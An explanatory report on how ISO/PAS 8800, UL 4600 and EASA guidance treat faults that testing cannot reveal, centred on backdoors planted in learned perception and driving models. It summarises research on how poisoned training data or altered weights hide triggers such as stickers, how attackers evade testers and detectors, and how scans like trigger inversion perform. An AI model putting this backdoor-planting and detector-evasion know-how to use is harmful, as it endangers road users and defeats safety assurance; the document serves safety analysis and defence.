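# How ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA guidance treat faults that testing cannot reveal

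## What counts as a fault that testing cannot reveal

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 explain how engineers should show that a road vehicle is safe when it contains a learned component, which is a part that learned its behaviour from data, such as a neural network that finds road signs in a camera image. The machine-learning guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same for aircraft. Cars and aircraft contain more and more learned components, and the usual methods of checking software are poorly suited to them.

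Tests miss faults mainly because they can examine only a small part of what a learned component might do. Many of these faults are accidents, but some could be deliberate. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a learned component during its development and that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. For example, if the trigger is a yellow sticker on a stop sign, a car stops at every ordinary stop sign but drives past one with the sticker. Until the trigger appears, the backdoor is dormant, meaning that it leaves no trace in ordinary behaviour.

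### How a learned component gets its behaviour

Programmers decide what conventional software does by writing instructions, whereas data mostly determine what a learned component does. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms, concentrates on supervised learning. In this method, engineers collect pairs (x, u), where x is an input such as a photograph and u is the correct answer, such as "stop sign". Training then adjusts the parameters θ of a function h_θ until its outputs agree closely with the answers in the collection. Engineers hope that h_θ will also come close to the right answer for photographs outside the collection.

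Training never reproduces the intended function exactly, and Delseny and colleagues give three reasons. The family of functions that the engineers picked may not contain a good enough one. The training data are only a sample of the possible inputs. The training procedure may also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best available. These errors are unintentional, but someone with access to the training data can add a deliberate one. If they add photographs of stop signs with yellow stickers and label them "speed limit", training will fit those examples as closely as the rest.

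Testers normally compare a component with a written specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why this does not work for machine learning. The training examples take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Engineers therefore have to assume that an input lying between two examples gets a response lying between their labels. A backdoor deliberately violates that assumption, so a sticker that changes a few pixels flips the answer.

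A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than anything a car's camera records, has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256^3072 possible images, or about 10^7398. Nearly all are meaningless noise, but the meaningful ones still outnumber any test set anyone could assemble. A mathematical proof covering all inputs would avoid this problem. However, the National Academies report that existing proof methods handle only narrow classes of change to an image and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

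If a fault appears on a fraction p of the inputs a car meets, and engineers run n independent tests under the same conditions, the chance that every test misses the fault is (1 − p)^n. For a fault that appears once in a million inputs, 100,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and engineers need roughly three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is a lot of tests, but a large fleet might be able to run them.

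### What verification and validation leave over

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its safety purpose. For example, a sign detector that reads every sign in its specification passes verification, but it fails validation if the specification omits the temporary signs at roadworks.

Even a system that passes both carries some risk, which engineers define as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after they have applied all their safety measures. Engineers do not expect to eliminate it. Philip Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that an "acceptably safe" vehicle has an acceptably low rate of losses, "but it's not going to be zero".

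Somebody then has to argue that the remainder is small enough. They usually do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each claim in it, such as "the car detects pedestrians at night", needs evidence and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. ISO/PAS 8800 calls the part about the AI system an assurance argument.

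For automated driving, the stated use includes an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions engineers designed the system to operate in, such as particular places, times, weather or speeds. The National Academies give the example of a system for freeways only, in daytime and good weather. A narrow ODD helps by shrinking the range of conditions that tests have to sample. However, an onboard component must then recognise when the car has left the ODD, and that component may be another learned one with errors of its own.

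### Faults, and insufficiencies where nothing has broken

Automotive engineers classify the causes of dangerous behaviour because different causes need different remedies. Two of the classes, random hardware failures and systematic failures, come from ISO 26262, the main standard on the safety of electronics in cars, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first part of that standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers both. In the standard's vocabulary, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part of the system fail.

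A random hardware fault occurs at an unpredictable time. A memory chip in one car's brake controller may fail after six years, while an identical chip in another car lasts twenty. Failures across many chips follow a probability distribution, so engineers can estimate the failure rate and add a second chip where the rate is too high.

*ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the software maker Ansys, explains that a systematic fault has a definite cause in development, manufacture or maintenance. The fault recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer supplies the speed in miles per hour to a braking routine that expects kilometres per hour, every car of that model will brake late, and a second copy of the software would do the same. According to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures around it removes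 the cause.

A different standard, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality, covers functional insufficiencies, which can lead a car to cause harm even though nothing has broken. ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake on a highway that misidentifies a road sign as the vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The camera, software and brake all work as designed, but the system is not good enough at distinguishing signs from cars. An insufficiency can lie in performance, as in this case, or in the specification, as when it omits an uncommon sign.

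The boundary between systematic faults and functional insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but separates them because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it, whereas ISO 21448 addresses the intended function itself. Which standards apply also depends on the product. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned component that estimates battery charge, uses ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but omits ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar.

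### Why a fault stays undiscovered

The fault classes cover what causes the danger but not why nobody noticed it, which matters just as much to a safety argument.

The simplest reason testing misses a fault is that nobody thought of the situation that triggers it. A lorry carrying new stop signs to a roadworks site might confuse a detector whose training photographs showed signs only on posts. Safety engineers call this an unknown unsafe scenario, meaning one that the developers have not identified and in which the system would behave dangerously. Such cases arise by chance at some rate p, however small, so more driving makes it more likely that somebody meets one. The National Academies therefore want systems in service to keep detecting novel situations, and their makers to keep collecting data on those situations and retraining the systems.

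In other cases developers know that a weakness exists but not how large it is. They may know that fog degrades the camera's performance, but not how badly on the roads where customers will drive. A clearer example is the novelty detector, which is supposed to raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. Engineers estimate its error rate by withholding some unusual objects from training and testing whether it flags them. The estimate holds only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter in service, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this beforehand.

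Adversarial attacks also belong here and are easily confused with backdoors. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input, perhaps with stickers on a sign, to exploit a weakness that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor is a weakness the attacker put there. Developers know about the accidental weakness and can measure it imperfectly. The National Academies found that researchers had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such attacks.

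A backdoor changes this calculation because the attacker who plants it chooses the trigger, and a sensible attacker chooses one that testers will not think of. In the formula above, p is the fraction of test inputs that set off the fault. If the trigger never occurs in the test conditions, p is zero and (1 − p)^n equals 1 for every n, so no number of tests will reveal the fault. The attacker can still produce the trigger on the road at any time, so its rarity during testing does not indicate how dangerous the fault is. Arguments from test mileage depend on test conditions resembling those of service, and the attacker has deliberately made the two differ in whether the trigger appears.

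The National Academies recommend that the verification and validation team be independent of the developers and collect its own data. This helps against mistakes that developers share with their data, but it helps less against backdoors, because an independent team has no more reason than the developers to photograph stop signs with yellow stickers. An attacker still needs access to the training data or the trained network, and a clumsy backdoor may degrade ordinary performance enough for somebody to notice. The next section covers how well careful attackers do in practice, which has to be determined by experiment.

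### Between safety and security

A backdoor fits the definition of a systematic fault almost exactly. It enters during development, is present in every vehicle that carries the component, acts every time its conditions recur, and goes away only when engineers change the component. Its trigger also fits what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a dangerous reaction. A safety engineer who looked only at the car's behaviour could not tell a backdoor from a flaw that arose by accident in training.

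But it originates in an attack, and the safety documents mostly leave attacks for other documents to cover. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and a table in it assigns attacks on vehicle security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. UL 4600, formally titled *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires a security plan but leaves most of the details of information security out of scope. Delseny and colleagues state that they do not address cybersecurity. These exclusions are understandable, because security is a large subject with its own specialists.

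A backdoor can be overlooked if the safety team treats deliberate attacks as a security matter and the security team treats wrong classifications as a safety matter. A security team typically guards against intruders who break into the car's network or forge a software update. But a backdoor may have arrived years earlier, in a dataset that a supplier bought or a network that somebody downloaded and adapted. When the trigger appears, the camera photographs the sign correctly and the network misclassifies it, so the security team can truthfully report that there was no intrusion. A thorough security team would also ask where the training data came from, but it may not have been clearly given that job.

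### The three texts and their legal force

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in December 2024 and adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a form ISO uses to release guidance before a full International Standard is ready. Like ISO standards in general, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and in October 2026 registered a project for the first part of a successor series of full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

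UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition, published in March 2023, added autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard's central requirement is a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement describes a bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, that would require makers of autonomous trucks in interstate commerce to produce a safety case. The organization presents UL 4600 as a way to do so.

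EASA differs in being a regulator, but its concept paper, the second issue of which appeared in March 2024 (EASA, 2024), is only guidance. It covers "Level 1" systems, which assist people, and "Level 2" systems, which work in a team with people and can take decisions under their oversight. Binding rules would come through a separate process. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, a draft released for comment, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives the consultation period as three months and mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, to extend the general framework to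 the rules for particular branches of aviation.

The first question about each text is whether it acknowledges that testing cannot reveal some faults. The second is how it compensates for them, whether through an argument about the unknown, monitoring of vehicles in service or a limit on where the system may operate. The third, which is harder to answer, is whether these measures still work when someone planted the fault and may have read the same guidance before choosing the trigger.

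## Experiments with hidden triggers in vision and driving models

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the earliest experiments on the subject, showed that a network with a backdoor can pass the accuracy test that most customers would run. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a network, tests it on photographs the firm has never seen, and accepts it if it reaches an agreed accuracy.

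### The BadNets road signs

The three researchers acted as the dishonest firm. They took a standard object-detection network and 8,612 photographs of American road signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of some stop-sign pictures, labelled those copies "speed limit", and trained the network on the altered and original pictures together. They did this with three different images as triggers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower) and compared the results with those of a network trained only on unaltered pictures.

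| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ordinary signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

All four networks would have met a customer's requirement of 85% average accuracy, and the one with the flower trigger scored higher than the clean one. Yet each backdoored network misread more than 90% of the stop signs that carried its trigger. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

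The attack was not perfectly hidden, because accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 percentage points. A tester who broke the score down by type of sign might have asked why. But a customer who outsources training usually has no version of the model trained without the trigger to compare with, and 82.9% accuracy on speed-limit signs does not look suspicious by itself.

Many firms adapt an existing network instead of training one from scratch, so Gu and colleagues also took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one derived from a clean network, so a customer choosing by test score would have picked the backdoored one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean version. The attack was much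 weaker than the original, but it survived retraining on clean data.

### The stop sign with a sticker

As a simplified version of the experiment, suppose a carmaker buys a camera model from a supplier. The model recognizes the stop signs in every test image, but it misses a stop sign with a particular small sticker on it, and the car doesn't stop.

The carmaker tests the model on 10,000 photographs that the supplier has never seen, 2,000 of which show stop signs. An honest model gets every stop sign right and makes 200 mistakes on other signs, for a score of 98%. The planted model gives the same answer as the honest one on every picture without the sticker, so it makes the same 200 mistakes. If k of the N test pictures show a stop sign with the sticker, and the honest model reads those signs correctly, then

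score of planted model = score of honest model − k/N.

With k = 0 the two scores are equal whatever N is.

| Test set | Honest model | Planted model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 photographs, none with the sticker | 98.00% | 98.00% |
| 10,000 photographs, one with the sticker | 98.00% | 97.99% |
| 100 photographs of stop signs with the sticker | 100% | 0% |

Even if the test set happens to include one photograph with the sticker, nobody will notice. A 98% score on 10,000 photographs typically varies by about 0.14 percentage points depending on which photographs are chosen, fourteen times the effect of one extra mistake.

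Putting stickers on the test signs, as the last row of the table suggests, works only if the tester guesses the right sticker. Twenty colours, twenty shapes, ten sizes and fifty positions on the sign make 200,000 possibilities, and photographing each one twenty times takes four million pictures. Attackers can also make a trigger work only under certain conditions. The test teams in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, built triggers that worked only on one type of sign, only in one part of it or only in one colour, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. A tester who put the right sticker in the wrong part of the sign would see a correct answer and miss the backdoor.

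A real sticker also causes some errors in networks without a backdoor. In BadNets, one such network's average accuracy fell from 90% to 82% on signs with the yellow square. So a few misread signs in a sticker test are weak evidence of a backdoor, but near-total failure with one sticker would be strong evidence.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Instead of guessing stickers, a tester could search more effectively by choosing each query based on earlier answers, or by examining the network's weights, the numbers set during training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test of either kind, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

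In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. The trainer can use the key to change any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer, h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h noticeably better than by guessing.

In the first of their two settings, the tester has only query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing answers without looking inside the classifier. The result covers any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, so that the answer changes when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. A tester would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. The proof assumes, as does most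 of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Someone who inspected the network's internals might well notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it. Even then, that person could not produce an input that triggers it.

In the second setting the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data. This result covers a much narrower class of models, chiefly networks with one hidden layer that add up randomly chosen waves:

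h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while the directions gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random numbers. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that look random and share a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input flips the waves, which flips the answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar result for another kind of one-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

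The proof does not show that ordinary trained networks contain such backdoors, or that poisoned photographs produce undetectable ones. Goldwasser and colleagues expected data poisoning to fall short of their standard for undetectability, because known statistical methods detect its traces. The full-access proof also relies on random features that training leaves unchanged, whereas training adjusts all of the many layers in a car's vision network. Goldwasser's team described the full-access result as a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

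A signature-based trigger is harder to use on roads because a signature depends on exact values, and a camera hardly ever records the same sign twice with the same pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some disturbance, but with a sticker on a wet sign, seen from a moving car, the codes would have to correct a lot of it.

### What has followed the proof

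Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the full-access result to networks more like those that companies use. They directly altered the weights of trained image classifiers, as a dishonest supplier could, and proved that detecting the change is as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. They tested three types of network on three sets of images, including one with 43 classes of German traffic signs.

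On the traffic signs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in 61% to 75% of cases on average, depending on the network, with large differences between runs. Three published detectors did little better than guessing. Across all tests, the rate at which they flagged planted networks was on average only 0.12 higher than the rate for clean ones, where a perfect detector would score 1 and guessing would score 0.

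However, the proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original with random noise added, so a buyer who holds the original can see that the weights have changed but not whether the change contains a trigger. In practice, the backdoor also reduced accuracy. On traffic signs, the loss ranged from 0.4 percentage points for the most modern network to 7.9 for the simplest, while the noise alone caused almost no loss. For the simplest network, an accuracy test might have raised more suspicion than the three detectors did, provided the buyer knew what score to expect.

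*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the random-wave construction in working code. Its tests compared models with and without the backdoor on fixed sets of inputs, leaving testers who adapt each query to the previous answer for future work. The paper also notes that the attacker adds the same offset to the input each time, which might show up in a log of the model's activity even if a single inspection finds nothing.

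*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for attackers who can only poison labelled training data, as in BadNets. For the attack to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs through ordinary training. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments with language models were consistent with this argument.

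This result helps an investigator who has already collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after several accidents. It helps the carmaker with the sticker problem much less, because none of its 10,000 photographs show the sticker. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

The theory implies that an attacker's options depend on their access. Someone who can only add images to a dataset has to plant a rule that the model can learn in training, while a supplier who delivers the finished weights has more ways to hide one.

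### Triggers on the road

Earlier experiments used signs in single photographs, while newer ones test systems that help steer a car, often with triggers that look like ordinary road scenery. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes an attack in which a traffic cone or a patch of mud triggers a fault in the component that finds lane markings. The researchers placed the cone at different points along the car's path in four real driving scenes, and the attack worked across viewing angles and conditions. They also photographed 50 real examples of the mud trigger.

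The trigger can also be a manoeuvre, as in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), where other vehicles drive along particular paths around the car. The researchers tested this on five driving agents that had learned from recorded data. They trained the agents to drive normally after similar manoeuvres, so that only the exact one would set off the unsafe behaviour. A tester who came close to the trigger by chance would therefore see only normal driving.

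*BadDreamer* (2026) is the most similar to the sticker example, because something disappears in both. It attacks a model that predicts the next few seconds of video, which a second component uses to choose the car's path. In a small share of the training clips, a delivery rider in yellow appears in the opening frames but not in the frames the model has to predict, so the model learns to associate the rider with a clear road ahead. The attacker does not alter the path-choosing component, so a team that tested it separately, with correct predictions as input, would find nothing wrong.

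With these triggers, an attacker has to choose between ease of use and a lower risk of discovery. Cones, mud and delivery riders turn up in ordinary test drives, so testers would probably notice a backdoor that responded to any cone. They are less likely to discover one that needs an unusual sticker or an exact manoeuvre, but somebody has to place the sticker or perform the manoeuvre on the road. Reese and colleagues found the same trade-off in text, where common phrases were less noticeable triggers than random words but sometimes set off the backdoor by accident.

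An object detector with a backdoor can perform very differently on ordinary images and on images with the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a collection of 288 detectors, three quarters of which had backdoors, including ones that made objects disappear. The researchers kept a backdoored detector only if its mean average precision was above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 on images with the trigger. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding the right objects without false alarms. Because they discarded backdoored detectors that missed either threshold, the collection cannot be used to estimate how often attacks fail.

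### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In a preliminary BadNets experiment with handwritten digits, the attack worked when 10% of the training images carried the trigger. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that the most common shares of poisoned data were lower, at 1% and 5%. Their own experiments went down to 0.5%, which would be about 43 photographs in a dataset the size of the BadNets road signs.

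They ran several defences with default settings on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One of them, Spectral Signatures, looks for training examples that stand out statistically. After this defence, triggers still worked 41% of the time on average with 0.5% of the data poisoned, and 95% of the time with 20% poisoned. So even if poisoning leaves the statistical traces that Goldwasser and colleagues expected, a standard tool may not remove the backdoor.

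Planting a hidden trigger also seems to require a minimum number of poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports tests on small add-ons for language models, using 21 phrases that included the true trigger. After training with five poisoned examples, the highest-scoring phrase scored 0.02, the same as for a clean add-on. The top score rose to 0.28 with fifteen examples and to 1.00, the maximum, with twenty-five. The exact numbers probably do not carry over to camera-based models, but they suggest that an attacker who uses too few poisoned examples will fail to plant a trigger.

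### How well detectors do

The TrojAI results are the best evidence that scanners can still find many backdoors. The programme's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research groups submitted detection programs, which ran on hidden models without human help. The early rounds used street scenes with traffic signs and coloured polygons as triggers, similar to the sticker example. Later rounds included object detectors with triggers that made them miss an object.

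Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a detection program gives a randomly chosen model with a planted trigger a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best programs based on trigger inversion, the most successful approach, scored between 0.86 and 0.93 in the five image-classification rounds. They did slightly better on object detectors, scoring 0.96 in one round and 0.93 in the next, which was harder.

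Trigger inversion works backwards from the wrong answer. For the stop sign, the program would search for the smallest patch that makes the camera model miss the sign, adjusting the patch step by step to increase the effect. If a tiny patch works on nearly every stop sign, the model may contain a hidden trigger. This search replaces the impractical list of 200,000 stickers, and the tester needs only some ordinary photographs and access to the model's internals.

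Evading detection can also make a backdoor less reliable. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for language models and an attacker who knows how it works and trains against it. As the attacker pushed detection towards chance, the share of triggers that worked fell to 23%, then 6%, then zero. With milder evasion the backdoor stayed fully effective, but the detector still had an AUC of 0.92. It is less clear whether attackers of camera models face an equally steep trade-off, because Choudhary and colleagues kept more than half of their traffic-sign triggers working while three detectors stayed near chance.

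The TrojAI scores may overstate how well detection would work on a single model from a supplier. In each object-detection round, the research groups could tune their programs on more than a hundred models with known answers, and Reese and colleagues found that programs easily became too specialised for one round. Most attacks in the early rounds were simple. Untampered networks also made detection harder because they have accidental weak spots, and a patch that exploits one can fool an untampered object detector more than half the time.

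The reliability of an alarm also depends on the share of models that have backdoors. Suppose a program catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.96 allows. If half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, nine alarms in ten are correct. If only one supplied model in a thousand has a backdoor, there are about 111 false alarms for each correct one. At that rate, a model that passes the scan is about nine times less likely to have a backdoor than an unscanned model, a useful but modest gain for a system that may have to show very low rates of dangerous failure.

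Attacks designed for stealth are harder to detect. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and ran three detection methods on them. The methods caught the BadNets attack but missed Narcissus, which leaves the labels of the poisoned pictures correct. In their review, only about 58% of the proposed defences had been tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence, and more than 73% had been tested on one of two sets of tiny images, one of handwritten digits and the other of small photographs. One TrojAI group developed a method that made backdoors harder to find by trigger inversion.

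The better reason for optimism is probably that the attacker needs access to the data, the training or the weights. A carmaker that collects its own photographs can inspect them. If 43 of 8,612 pictures carry the trigger, a random sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, and a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is easy to spot. Inspection would be harder if the pictures with the trigger had correct labels, as in Narcissus.

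A carmaker that buys a finished network often cannot do this, because it may never see the training photographs. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and ready-made models used in modern AI. They also say that insiders can plant a backdoor more easily than outsiders, and they recommend combining scans with checks on where data and models came from. For the camera model with the sticker problem, a record of who handled the photographs and the weights may be more informative than another 10,000 test images.

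## ISO/PAS 8800: residual risk in road-vehicle AI

A carmaker that bought the camera model with the sticker problem would probably use ISO/PAS 8800 to decide what evidence of safety it needs. The document applies to any type of AI whose function affects safety in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It does not cover how AI outside the vehicle is developed, such as a roadside system that detects objects for passing cars, but engineers still have to consider how that system affects the car (ISO, 2024).

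ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800 and gives away only the contents list, foreword and introduction. Public information about the individual clauses therefore comes from papers in which engineers quote or summarise them, but for some clauses only the heading is public.

### Two older standards

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. It also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 does not cover. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO 21448 does not apply to this controller because its safety does not depend on sensing the surroundings. All three documents apply to a camera model that reads stop signs.

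ISO 26262 ties the amount of safety work to the risk. Engineers rate each hazardous event for the severity of the injuries (S1 to S3), the likelihood of being in the driving situation (E1 to E4) and the difficulty of controlling the car (C1 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, where a total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals are rated "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary quality control is enough.

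Exposure refers to the driving situation, not to whatever triggers the fault. If a driverless car misses a stop sign, exposure is therefore E4, because stop signs are common, even if the fault occurs only when the sign has a yellow sticker. Severity is S3 because people may die, and controllability is C3 because nobody is there to brake, so the total is 10. An engineer who mistakenly rated exposure to stop signs with yellow stickers would choose E1 and get a total of 7, the lowest ASIL. This mistake would be dangerous if the fault was planted, because the attacker decides how often the sticker appears.

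A low rating can also lead engineers to overlook a component. Abbaspour's team analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The system can mistake a similar nearby road for the motorway and offer hands-off driving where it doesn't work. The hazard's ratings of S2, E2 and C2 add up to 6, which made it QM under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still required an assessment of the residual risk, because severity and controllability were both above zero. Camera models in cars with a supervising driver often get QM ratings, and a backdoor in one of them might receive little attention if the safety team applied only ISO 26262.

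ISO 26262 also calls for engineers to fix every error they find. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that this is unrealistic for perception. Their paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. If a requirement says that the car must locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, intensive testing will always turn up violations. Engineers can make them rarer but cannot eliminate them. ISO 21448 suits this kind of problem better because its aim is to reduce risk to an acceptable level.

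### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves safely in them. This gives four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an ordinary stop sign in daylight | Area 2: a stop sign in thick fog, where developers know the camera struggles |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd arrangement of signs that nobody considered but the car handles correctly | Area 3: a lorry carrying stop signs, which nobody considered and the car obeys by braking on a motorway |

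Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use. If they disable self-driving in thick fog, the foggy stop sign no longer causes harm. They shrink area 3 by searching for new scenarios through analysis, simulation and test drives. Once they find the lorry scenario, it moves to area 2, where they can work on it. They can't show that area 3 is empty, so they argue that the remaining risk from areas 2 and 3 is acceptable.

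Whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on the criterion. Abbaspour and Mahadevan's paper lists several principles that ISO 21448 allows, including that the system should be at least as safe as what it replaces and that any new risks should be smaller than the safety benefit. Engineers then turn the principle into a numerical limit they can test. One of the paper's examples is one undesired event per million kilometres.

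The stop sign with the sticker belongs in area 3, but somebody knows about it, which isn't true of the lorry. That affects the arithmetic as well as the search. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 40 kilometres a day, four million kilometres in total. A limit of one event per million kilometres allows four events a day. If an attacker puts one sticker on a sign that 100 of these cars pass, there could be 100 missed stops that day. Even if the carmaker had good evidence for its average over normal driving, that average would be of little use in predicting that day's missed stops.

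### What ISO leaves to each project

In the introduction, ISO acknowledges that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce the residual risk of AI to an acceptable level, because AI has too many uses in cars and the technology is changing too fast. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, using the principles in the document.

Here ISO frankly admits that it is difficult to write one set of rules for every system, but it does not mention faults that testing cannot reveal. This leaves a carmaker a lot of freedom. It can claim in its argument that nobody tampered with the training data, and collect evidence for that claim. It could also write an argument that never raises the possibility of tampering, and an independent assessor might find it hard to name the specific requirement that the carmaker had missed.

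ISO also places hazard analysis outside the document's scope and leaves it to engineers who work on the whole vehicle under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083, a newer specification for automated driving. So one team decides that missing a stop sign is dangerous, and another works out how to make the camera model reliable enough. This division makes sense for accidental faults, because a missed stop sign is equally dangerous whatever caused it. But the vehicle team may not know that the training photographs came from an outside supplier, and the AI team may not think it's their job to ask who would want the car to miss a sign.

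### From the sticker to the missed stop

Clause 6.7 contains a model of how AI causes harm. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the chipmaker NVIDIA, quotes the model's main steps. A triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which results in an AI error that can spread through the AI system. The paper adds that clause 13.3 requires a safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in this chain.

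The sticker example fits the model well:

- The yellow sticker is the triggering condition.
- The link that training created between the sticker and "no stop sign" is the fault or insufficiency.
- The missing detection is the AI error.
- The planning software receives no stop sign, and the car drives on.

The model can therefore describe a backdoor without any change, but engineers have to fill in the first two steps, and they know about neither. Clause 6.7.2 sorts root causes into classes, but the public text contains only its heading, so readers without the paid text cannot tell whether one of the classes covers deliberate changes to training data.

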